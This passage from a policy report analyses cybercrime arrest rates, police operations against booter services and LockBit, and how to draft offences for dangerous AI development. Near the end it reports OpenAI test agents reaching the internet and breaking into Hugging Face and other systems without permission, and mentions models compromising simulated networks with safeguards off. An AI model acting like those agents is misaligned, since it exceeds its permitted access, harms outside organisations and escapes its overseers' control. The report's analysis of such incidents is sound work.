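| United States, 2016 | 871–927 arrests | About 1.8 million incidents, if one victim in six reports | 0.05% |
| England and Wales, 2017 | Under 50 convictions | Over 1.2 million estimated offences | Under 0.005% |
| UK, 2019 | 57 prosecutions | 17,600 reported cases | 0.3% |
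| England and Wales, 2023–24 | 199 offences at a first hearing | About 71,000 reported incidents | 0.3% |
| England and Wales, 2023–24 | 199 offences at a first hearing | About 1 million estimated incidents | 0.02% |

The three rates of 0.3% match partly by chance, since they measure different things (arrests, prosecutions and charges). Still, only a very large error in any of them would bring computer crime close to the 18% rate for American property crime.

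Most British cybercrime cases fail long before anyone has to prove who carried out the attack. Police closed 87% of cases without an investigation and devoted less than 1% of their resources to cybercrime, according to a study by the victim-support organisation The Cyber Helpline, summarised in SecureWorld (2024). The study found that 36% of victims went to the police, a far higher share than in the household survey, perhaps because the study covers a wider range of online harm.

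A United Nations survey, which Peters and Jordan also report, produced much more encouraging numbers. In six countries, police recorded about 25 suspects for every 100 recorded offences of illegal access and computer-related fraud and forgery. One country in Eastern Europe could calculate a conviction rate, which was below 10%. But most of the nearly 70 governments surveyed could not provide enforcement statistics, and those that could may have had better policing as well as better records. The rates also exclude crimes that police never recorded.

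American agencies have also lacked a common way to count cybercrimes. If someone steals money with a hacked password, police might record it as fraud without noting that a computer was involved. In 2022 Congress called for a standard classification of cybercrime, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published one in *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025). Better categories would make the denominator more consistent, but it would still leave out attacks that victims never report or never notice.

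### The risk to an attacker

As in the earlier illustration, a small risk per attack adds up for a prolific attacker. If each attack carries an independent 0.3% chance of arrest, someone who carries out 300 attacks faces a chance of

*1 − 0.997³⁰⁰ = 59%*

of arrest at some point. At Third Way's lower rate of 0.05%, the same 300 attacks carry a 14% chance.

Independence is a bad assumption, mainly because attackers differ so much in their risk of arrest. For example, one attacker in ten might live within reach of the police and run a 3% risk with each attack, while the other nine live in countries that will never extradite them and run no risk. The average risk on the first attack is still 0.3%. But if each attacker sets out to make 300 attacks, the police will almost certainly catch the one within reach and never catch the others, so about 10% of attackers will be arrested, rather than the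 59% calculated by assuming independence.

The risk of being caught may also change with each attack a person carries out. It may grow, because attackers reuse servers and usernames, so police can use evidence from the fortieth attack to solve the first 39. It may also shrink, because someone who has gone uncaught through 200 attacks has had a lot of practice. Police will also work much harder on an attack that disrupts a capital city than on a stolen email password. *‘Selfish Bravado’ Behind TfL Cyber-Attack, Judge Says as Pair Jailed* (Poireault, 2026) reports that two people who attacked London's transport authority in 2024 pleaded guilty and were each jailed for five and a half years.

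There is a further problem with reading an arrest rate as a risk. Police normally arrest a person once, however many attacks that person has carried out. If the average attacker is behind *n* of the reported incidents, then

*share of attackers arrested = n × arrests / incidents*

With Third Way's 0.3%, the share of attackers arrested depends on *n*, the average number of reported incidents per attacker. The share is 3% if *n* is 10, and 30% if *n* is 100. If *n* were about 320, police would be arresting every attacker in the country's statistics while making only 3 arrests per 1,000 complaints. Nobody believes they are, but without a reasonable estimate of *n*, we can't tell from the 0.3% figure whether the system almost never catches anyone or catches a fair number of prolific offenders. Such an estimate would be hard to make, since it requires knowing which unsolved attacks the same person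 committed.

Deterrence depends more on the risk an attacker expects to face over a year or a career, compared with the income, than on the risk from a single attack. A student who launches one attack out of spite can reasonably ignore a 0.3% risk, but someone who plans to live off extortion for ten years can't, unless they live in a country that protects them.

### Deterrence, disruption and displacement

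When police act against a criminal service and attacks fall, the cause may be disruption or displacement rather than deterrence. In disruption, criminals still want to attack but have lost the means, because police have seized a website or locked up the only person who could run it. Displacement occurs when they move to another service, method or victim, so that a fall in one place hides a rise in another.

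These explanations imply different patterns. The effect of disruption should fade as criminals rebuild, and displacement should produce growth elsewhere. Deterrence should be visible among people who still have access to a working service.

Researchers have tested this best on "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. A customer pays around $20 a month, types in a target and gets an attack that usually lasts five to ten minutes. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam. Researchers can measure the trade because the attacks leave traces on networks across the internet, and many booters publish running totals of their attacks.

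### Fifteen seized websites

On 19 December 2018 the FBI seized the web addresses of 15 booters. Earlier that year, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues had bought attacks from four booters and aimed them at their own equipment, so they knew what such an attack looked like. For *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), they searched for the same pattern in traffic records from before and after the seizure. The records came from two internet providers and a major internet exchange, where networks pass data to one another.

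Booters of this kind send small requests to badly configured servers, called reflectors, and forge the victim's address as the sender, so the reflectors flood the victim with much larger replies. After the seizure, requests to several kinds of reflector fell sharply. At the exchange, daily requests to one kind dropped to about 23% of their previous level over the following 30 days. But Kopp and colleagues found no significant fall in the traffic that reached victims or in the number of systems under attack.

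One of the seized booters had visitors at a new address within three days. Its operators had registered that address six months earlier and kept it in reserve. Kopp and colleagues could log in there with the account they had opened at the old address.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) reported a more favourable result for the same operation. Using five years of data from sensors that pose as reflectors, together with the booters' own totals, it found that attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Kopp and colleagues, to avoid false alarms, counted as victims only systems that received more than one gigabit per second of traffic from more than ten reflectors. That filter excludes many small attacks on home connections, which are the booters' main business. The seizure quite possibly reduced the number of teenagers'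 attacks for a while without reducing the number of large ones.

Collier and colleagues also found that well-publicised trials and sentences of people who ran booters had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. This suggests that an exemplary sentence may not deter the rest of the market, although the customers may not have known about the court cases.

### A larger operation, with fake websites

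Police tried again on a larger scale on 14 December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then in operation, and American and British police arrested several suspected operators. Police seized 13 more addresses in May 2023. Britain's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters. When customers looking for a replacement opened accounts there, the agency showed them a warning, and officers visited a few of them.

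Vu, Kristoff and colleagues helped the police choose which sites to target and hosted the notice shown on the seized sites, so they could watch customers arrive and, in some cases, move to another site. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) combines data on these visits with millions of attack records, the booters' own totals, and conversations on hacking forums and Telegram.

More than half of the sites taken down in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and all of the sites taken down in the second came back, typically within two days. The new addresses looked almost the same as the old ones but attracted 80–90% fewer visitors. The first wave cut the worldwide volume of denial-of-service attacks by 20–40%, and the second had little effect. The overall reduction lasted about six weeks at most.

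After a short disruption, attacks recovered even though most of the lost visitors did not return to the resurrected sites, so many customers were probably displaced to competitors. The forum conversations also contain some evidence of deterrence, since users came to see the market as less safe and some operators left it. This evidence is hard to weigh because people who say on a forum that they are quitting may have several reasons and may not mean it.

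Vu and colleagues think that arresting individual operators may achieve little in a market like this, because their customers can move to competitors. They see more promise in targeting services that many booters share, such as payment and hosting. Two measures have targeted shared services without anyone having to identify a culprit. PayPal closed accounts linked to booters in 2017, and the booters' income fell significantly until they switched to cryptocurrency. In 2024 the National Crime Agency asked Google at least 25 times to remove booters from its search results, and they have now almost disappeared from search engines.

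### Advertisements and banners

The best evidence of deterrence comes from an advertising campaign that cost a few thousand pounds. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency showed Google advertisements to people in Britain who searched for denial-of-service attacks, telling them that such attacks were illegal. According to a study by Collier and colleagues, attacks on British targets stayed level for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

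These customers could still use booters cheaply, so disruption can't explain the result. Displacement is also unlikely to explain much of it, although some users may have chosen foreign targets instead. Because the comparison is between countries and the advertisements weren't randomly assigned, something else about Britain in early 2018 could have been responsible. When police in other European countries later bought similar advertisements, the short-term results were mixed.

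Vu and colleagues note that many booter customers wrongly believe that using the services is legal, or that nobody enforces the law. The campaign may have worked because a warning could correct that belief in seconds, whereas a professional extortionist would learn nothing new from it.

The criminologist David Maimon and his colleagues set up computers for intruders to break into, and randomly chose which ones would show intruders, once inside, a banner warning them about unauthorised access (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014, *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*). The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions, and the second used 502 computers and recorded 3,768.

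The banner made intrusions shorter, but it did not reduce their number or make intruders leave at once. Because the banner was assigned at random, it is hard to attribute the difference to anything else. Criminologists call this effect restrictive deterrence, meaning that offenders limit what they do to lower their risk without giving up crime. Shorter intrusions may not do less harm, because a program can copy a great deal of data in a minute. It is also uncertain how many of the intruders were people who could read a banner, since much of the hacking on the internet is automated.

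### Does joining a treaty help?

*Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) compared denial-of-service attacks recorded in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008, as some of those countries put the Budapest Convention into force. Enforcing the convention was associated with a fall of at least 11.8% in attacks, but countries that had made a reservation about international cooperation saw no such fall.

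The difference between the two groups suggests that attackers cared about whether police in different countries would work together, and so about the likelihood of punishment. If they had merely been responding to a new offence, the reservation should not have mattered much. But countries choose when to join a treaty, and a government that joins without reservations may also be improving its defences and its police.

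Hui, Kim and Wang also found signs that some attacks moved to other countries, so the worldwide fall was probably smaller than 11.8%. That might not matter to a country deciding whether to join, since it would still avoid the attacks that moved. The figure is also old, from a time when renting an attack was much less common than it is now.

### After LockBit

Ransomware is a harder test, because the offenders are professionals and many live in Russia. In February 2024, police led by the National Crime Agency and the FBI took over the servers and website of LockBit, then the most active ransomware group. LockBit rented its software to other criminals for a share of the ransoms, so it depended on their trust. The police used LockBit's website to publish details of the operation, and announced that they had found data from victims who had paid LockBit to delete it.

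Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated in early 2025 that victims worldwide had paid about $814 million in ransoms in 2024, down 35% from $1.25 billion in 2023. Payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024.

The number of attacks did not fall in the same way. Ransomware groups run "leak sites", where they name victims and threaten to publish stolen data. Orange Cyberdefense's *Security Navigator 2026* counts the victims and the groups on these sites:

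| Year | Victims named on leak sites | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 2,169 | 41 |
| 2023 | 4,092 | 57 |
| 2024 | 4,478 | 76 |
| 2025, first nine months | 4,685 | 89 |

Other groups evidently had plenty of opportunity to expand after LockBit collapsed, which looks like displacement. The rise in named victims is limited evidence of this, however, because groups mostly name victims who have not paid. If more victims refuse to pay, the lists on the groups' sites grow longer even if the number of attacks stays the same. Some groups may also invent victims to look more successful.

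The police probably deserve some of the credit for the fall in payments, but other changes may also have contributed. Another large group, BlackCat, shut down in March 2024 after apparently cheating one of its own partners, and many companies had better backups than a few years earlier. If paying does not get the data deleted, victims have less reason to pay, and each attack earns less. This is the most plausible effect of the operation, and it has little to do with fear of prison. In Becker's terms, the operation lowered the income from the offence, *Y*, more clearly than it raised the probability of conviction, *p*.

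### Cheaper attacks and the same number of detectives

All of these rates come from a period when a serious attack took skilled labour. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the hardest of the institute's simulated company networks without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

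The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A criminal would have to get round the safeguards or find a comparable model without them. Even so, the computing bill was low. At Third Way's lower rate of 0.05%, and on the generous assumption that every arrest leads to 36 months in prison, the expected punishment per attack is just over half a day. The attacker in the earlier illustration, who would pay $300 to avoid a day in prison, would pay about $164 to avoid that punishment, which is roughly the same as the computing bill.

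If police can make only a fixed number of arrests, more attacks mean a lower arrest rate per attack. What happens to the risk per attacker depends on who is responsible for the extra attacks. These figures are invented:

| | Attackers | Attacks each | Arrests | Arrests per attack | Attackers arrested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 3,000 | 100 | 900 | 0.3% | 30% |
| The same attackers do ten times as much | 3,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 0.03% | 30% |
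| Ten times as many people attack | 30,000 | 100 | 900 | 0.03% | 3% |

If existing attackers use AI to do more, each runs the same risk as before for perhaps ten times the income. If AI brings in people who previously lacked the skill, the risk to each attacker falls to a tenth of what it was. The newcomers may be easier to catch, since they are less experienced and many will live in countries where the police can reach them. But detectives would still need time to investigate them, and British police already close most cases without an investigation.

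Police could increase their capacity by using AI. *IOCTA 2026*, a threat assessment by the EU police agency Europol, predicts that criminals will launch attacks faster and on a larger scale, and concludes that police must adopt AI themselves. AI could help most with reading work, such as sorting complaints and finding those that involve the same attacker, so that one investigation covers 500 attacks instead of five. Even if the number of arrests stayed the same, detectives could then focus on the most prolific attackers, which would raise those attackers' risk of being caught. But AI would not make other governments more willing to extradite suspects, and courts would still need time to hear each case.

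## Drafting an offence of dangerous AI development

The wording of a new AI offence determines how much the police have to find out, though it can't give them more detectives. If the law forbids building a dangerous system, prosecutors have to convince a jury that the system was dangerous, whereas if it forbids training a large model without a licence, they have to prove only that the model was large and its developer unlicensed. Drafters also have to choose the mental element, the penalty and how far the law applies abroad, and decide whether to punish companies or the people in them.

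The most sweeping American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S.5493), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause other advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to write safety rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Unless both chambers pass it first, it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

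### What to forbid

A drafter has roughly five options:

| What the law forbids | What the prosecutor must show |
| --- | --- |
| Building a system for a harmful purpose | What its maker meant it for |
| Building a system with a forbidden capability | What it can do |
| Building a system with a warning trait | That it has the trait |
| Training above a compute threshold without a licence | How much computing the training took |
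| Failing to report | That a duty applied and no report arrived |

An offence based on purpose suits malicious AI development. The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, used one against AI tools for producing child sexual abuse images. It proposed up to five years in prison for anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a program made or adapted for that use. A prosecutor could cite the training images or the maker's advertisements as evidence of purpose, and would not need to measure how well the program works. But this kind of offence wouldn't cover a company that builds something hazardous for a respectable reason, because the company has no harmful purpose.

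S.5493 relies on capability instead. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system counts as superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier outline by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader, covering systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so.

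Under the first test, the lawyers would argue about which humans and which tasks to use. A model may beat the average adult at tax law and lose to a specialist. Each side would also hire an expert with a different list of tasks. A model that beats humans at 55 of 100 tasks beats them at most of the list, but if ten of those 55 are left out, it beats them at 45 of 90, which is only half.

Developers' own statements would help the prosecution only a little. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the ban, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI about as capable as a person, so the defence would answer that Brockman was describing something short of superintelligence.

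The second test is even harder to meet, because nobody can safely check whether a system could disempower humanity. A prosecutor would have to show that the system had abilities such as hacking and persuasion, and convince a jury that together they were enough.

Capability is also hard to know before training is finished, so a developer may not learn that a system is banned until it has built it. The sponsors' outline would help by punishing attempts too, since an attempt normally requires an intention to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it, but not a finished product. Prosecutors could cite a name as evidence of intent, such as Superintelligence Labs, which Meta gave to an AI division in 2025, but a company that avoided the word "superintelligence" would be harder to convict.

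Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a more ordinary kind of fact. The pause in S.5493 would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, starting at once and lasting until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Investigators would have to estimate the size of a training run, but they could check the department's own records to see whether the company had a charter.

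The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. It also required that the model be general-purpose, or designed for a risky field such as biology or hacking. This second condition excludes a giant weather model, but it gives lawyers another point to dispute. Either threshold would miss a small model trained for one harmful task. As training methods improve, developers can get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models each year.

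### The warning traits

S.5493 would also ban systems well short of superintelligence if they display a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The definition, as quoted in the libertarian magazine Reason, covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason counts six listed examples, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of the six, and using it only inside the company would count as deployment.

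A model's ability to hack or deceive is much easier to prove than superintelligence. Testers can watch a model break into a network, as the UK AI Security Institute did with two OpenAI models. Deception may be even easier to prove, since a chatbot that successfully bluffs a person at poker has, on a literal reading of the term, deceived a human.

Reason objects that the bill would therefore outlaw AI already in use. It cites the sponsors' September press release, which said that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". It also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI used in research. Lawyers could dispute whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers automating research, which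 it does not qualify with "greatly".

The objection seems right, judging by the wording that Reason quotes. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true of spam filters, for example, but it is hard to see how the leading general-purpose models would fall outside it.

The sponsors might reply that they want to reach those models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites recent admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped control and hacked other companies. All three had promised to stop or delay development if the risks outgrew their safeguards, and the sponsors think none has taken meaningful steps to back up that promise. Casar also argues that no other industry sets its own limits based on how much risk it is willing to take. Some people in the industry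 support the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

Others object to the ban itself. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) argues that it would mean giving up both medical advances and lower costs for families. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

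Even people who want a pause have reason to worry about a crime this broad. Anyone who downloaded a sufficiently capable open-weight model would possess a banned system, and the statute would give little indication of whom prosecutors would charge. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give fair warning or that invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing clause about crimes that pose a "serious potential risk" of injury, partly because judges had to estimate the risk from an imagined typical case. A ban on anything that "could lead to" superintelligence is open to a similar challenge, at least for traits outside the list. The listed traits are less vulnerable because a tester can observe them in a real system.

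A drafter could give developers more certainty by specifying a test and a score. For example, the law could cover any model that breaks into a specified test network in at least five of ten attempts. Developers could then tell whether the law covered their model, but they could also train a model to fail that particular test. If the regulator kept the test secret to prevent this, developers would lose fair warning of what the law covered.

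Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. According to Reason, S.5493 uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. A narrower bill would need a definition that distinguishes a model designing its successor from a programmer accepting an AI-suggested line of code.

### The state of mind

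The criminal penalties in S.5493 cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A prosecutor could probably prove that a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) was aware of the risk by using its published forecasts, test results and internal messages. Proving that taking the risk was unjustified would be harder. American courts often ask whether the defendant departed grossly from how a law-abiding person would have behaved, and the company would answer that all its competitors were doing the same thing.

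A recklessness standard can also discourage testing, because a company that tests its model for hacking ability and writes down the result creates evidence against itself. It would have less to hand over if it never ran the test, although a prosecutor could argue that failing to test was reckless too.

The 2024 Senate bill would have avoided most of these problems by involving a regulator before release. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have had to test it for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and send the results to a new office in the Commerce Department. If the office opened a review, it had 90 days to finish and could then prohibit the release. Anyone who knowingly released the model despite a prohibition faced up to ten years in prison. Knowledge is usually harder to prove than recklessness, but here the regulator's letter would have provided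 most of the proof. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Wilfulness is a stricter requirement, because it often means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. According to CoinGeek, a wilful violation of Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill against Chinese AI would carry up to 20 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million, or both. In theory, someone could go to prison for downloading the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, but a teenager who had never heard of the law would have a good defence.

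Lawmakers can also require no mental element. This is common for regulatory fines but hard to defend for long prison sentences, since a developer could take every sensible precaution and still be guilty.

### Companies, officers and staff

S.5493 covers both people and companies. Under American federal law, a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. But the prosecutor must normally prove that an employee had the required state of mind. In a large AI company, one team may plan the training run, another may test the model and a third may deal with the regulator, so perhaps no single employee knows enough to be guilty. British law has traditionally been narrower, requiring the guilty person to be senior enough to count as the company's directing mind.

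Casar complains that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", and food law offers a way to convict executives without proving that they knew of a violation. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning to others, because his position gave him the authority to prevent the violation. He was fined $250, and courts would be much less willing to apply the same reasoning to a crime that carries 20 years in prison. But a law could make each company name an officer who signs its safety reports, so that at least one person could not claim ignorance.

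Liability for ordinary staff might deter quite well, because AI engineers have a lot to lose and can easily find other work. But it could also discourage them from reporting violations, since an engineer who helped train a forbidden model and then regretted it would risk prison by telling the authorities. A defence for employees who promptly report a violation would reduce that risk.

### Reach abroad

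The 2024 bill applied to models that people in the United States could use, wherever the developer was. A foreign company with no presence there could therefore have broken American law, but its directors, like foreign hackers, would have been safe from arrest at home.

Dual criminality would also stop Britain from extraditing a researcher for building a system with a precursor trait, unless British law forbade that too.

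A bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel would bring British law closer to an offence of dangerous AI development. It would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Because it covers operation, it could apply to someone who runs a system that somebody else built. Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech proposing a new law. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. Bills introduced this way rarely become law without government support. The second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill, was set for 13 November.

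The two bills could make extradition between Britain and America easier, but they would not stop a government that wants superintelligence for itself. S.5493 would therefore require American officials to pursue international agreements on a ban. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, though even its supporters do not expect governments to adopt it soon.

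Another, more modest measure in the 2024 bill would have required companies that sell advanced chips or rent out computing power to record their foreign customers' names, IP addresses, locations and ultimate owners, and to report suspicious customers. Investigators would then have had a name to start from without waiting ten months for another government to answer a request.

### How heavy a penalty

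The sponsors of S.5493 compare its 20-year maximum to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Based on the Italian data, a maximum that long might somewhat deter patient company directors but would add little deterrence for most other offenders. Nuclear weapons are also much easier to outlaw than dangerous AI, because inspectors can measure physical materials such as plutonium.

Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, explains as forced dissolution. Prosecutors might hesitate to use it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its conviction for obstructing justice, and thousands of employees who had done nothing wrong lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. American prosecutors have since often preferred to settle with large companies.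 Dissolving an AI company would also leave its models intact, so the outline would have the new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

Fines are easier to impose but may be too small to deter large companies. The 2024 bill allowed up to $1 million a day for breaking its rules. A year of maximum fines would total $365 million, which is 73% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million but only 0.7% for one with $50 billion. The larger company might willingly pay that to release a model before its rivals. The European Union's AI Act instead lets regulators fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for the larger company.

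### Laws that rely on disclosure

The American states that have passed laws on frontier AI developers have mostly avoided defining which models are too dangerous to build. They require companies to publish information and report incidents, and they punish violations with civil fines.

| Law | Status | Main duties | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Civil fine of up to $1 million per violation |
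| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Civil fine of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, and an independent audit every year from 2028 | Civil fines |

New York's duties apply to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

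Failure to publish a required document is easy to prove. Suppose a large developer has to publish a safety framework by 1 January, and on 2 January there isn't one on its website. The state can prove the company's size from its accounts and the missing framework from a screenshot. It doesn't have to run the model, define intelligence or explain neural networks to a jury. The claim is also civil, so the standard of proof is lower than in a criminal case.

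Reporting an incident involves more judgement, because the developer has to notice the event and decide whether it is serious enough to report. If the developer reports nothing, the regulator may never learn about the event. Whistleblowers and auditors are useful because they can tell the state about an event that the developer kept to itself.

The more serious gap is that a company can fully obey a disclosure law and still build something very dangerous. It can publish a thin framework, follow it, and accurately report each incident as it happens. These laws also generally exclude companies below their thresholds, and a criminal training a model to write ransomware will not publish a safety framework.

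A federal bill that Hawley sponsored would go further. It has been in committee since September 2025, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Developers would have to give the energy secretary their code, training data and model weights on request, and would face a fine of $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without complying, according to Reason (2025). The regulator could then study the model itself instead of relying on the company's description. Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

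Disclosure can even protect a developer from liability. Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would shield developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 people, in certain cases involving weapons or autonomous AI. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, follow the protocol before release, and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that caused the harm through carelessness could therefore use its published documents as part of its defence.

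### One offence, drafted two ways

Suppose a legislature is worried about AI that can break into computer networks. It could write the offence around capability:

> A person commits an offence by developing an AI system that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help, if the person knows that the system can do this or is reckless as to whether it can.

A prosecutor would have to prove that:

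1. the defendant developed the system;
2. it could break into networks without human help at the time of the alleged offence;
3. those networks were well defended;
4. the defendant knew of the ability or was reckless about it.

Alternatively, the legislature could write the offence around a duty:

> Anyone who intends to train an AI system with more than 10²⁶ operations must notify the regulator at least 30 days before training starts. A person who knowingly starts such training without having given this notice commits an offence.

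Here the prosecutor would have to prove that:

1. the defendant started the training run;
2. it used, or was set to use, more than 10²⁶ operations;
3. the regulator had received no notice 30 days earlier;
4. the defendant knew how large the run would be and that nobody had sent the notice.

Suppose the chances of proving the four elements of the capability offence are 95%, 60%, 70% and 50%. These numbers are invented, but multiplying them, as with the steps of the enforcement chain, gives about a 20% chance of conviction. For the duty offence, chances of 95%, 90%, 99% and 85% give about 72%. Both figures assume that investigators already know about the project. If a hidden project has only a 5% chance of being discovered, its developer's risk of conviction is about 1% under the first offence and 3.6% under the second, so better drafting makes little difference.

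The two versions also catch different people:

| Developer | Capability version | Duty version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company that gives notice, then builds a model it knows can break into well-defended networks | Guilty | Not guilty |
| A company that knowingly trains a giant weather model without notice | Not guilty | Guilty |
| A student who turns a small open-weight model into an effective hacking tool | Guilty, if altering a model counts as developing it | Not guilty, because the run is far below the threshold |

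The third row matters most for malicious AI development. A threshold low enough to cover the student would also cover thousands of university projects and small businesses, so a separate offence based on purpose would suit the student's case better.

For large companies, the legislature could combine the duty with a regulator's power to prohibit a model, as the 2024 bill did. After notice, tests and a review, the regulator would decide whether the model was too dangerous. The company could appeal, and if it lost and released the model anyway, the prosecution would need to prove only the prohibition and the release. Experts would still argue about what the model could do, but they would do so before any trial, and nobody would have to prove the danger beyond reasonable doubt.

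This design depends on whether a regulator can judge a new model in 90 days and on what the prohibition covers. The 2024 bill defined deployment as giving people access outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore have kept a prohibited model on its own computers and used it to design the next one.

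## When the developer is known: the OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face

An AI model can do harm even if its developer never releases it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing entered outside computer systems without permission, including those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to an internal research model. OpenAI is a large, easily located American company, so its case is a good test of how far the enforcement chain gets when the developer is already known.

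### From an unknown attacker to a known company

These are the main dates, mostly by OpenAI's own account:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet without permission during a training run |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents disrupt an internal system; it makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 10–12 July | Agents gain access to Hugging Face's systems |
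| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses that the agents were its own |

Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. It had recorded more than 17,000 events during the attack and had reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Detectives might have traced the agents by the slow methods that led the FBI to Park Jin Hyok. OpenAI had its own logs and connected its agents to the break-in within a day of its alert.

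The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a different order of events, in which OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. That version would be worse for OpenAI, because its monitoring would have missed the agents altogether. In both versions, the public learned who was responsible because OpenAI announced it.

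Some of the detection also depended on OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has since warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. Some of those organisations had presumably not noticed.

A bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler is meant to make attribution depend less on the developer. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) explains that a federal standards agency would have a year to write standards for identifying who is behind an AI agent, which would be voluntary for most organisations. The standards could help a company recognise legitimate agents on its network, but an agent that breaks in with someone else's password would probably not identify its owner correctly.

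### No border to cross

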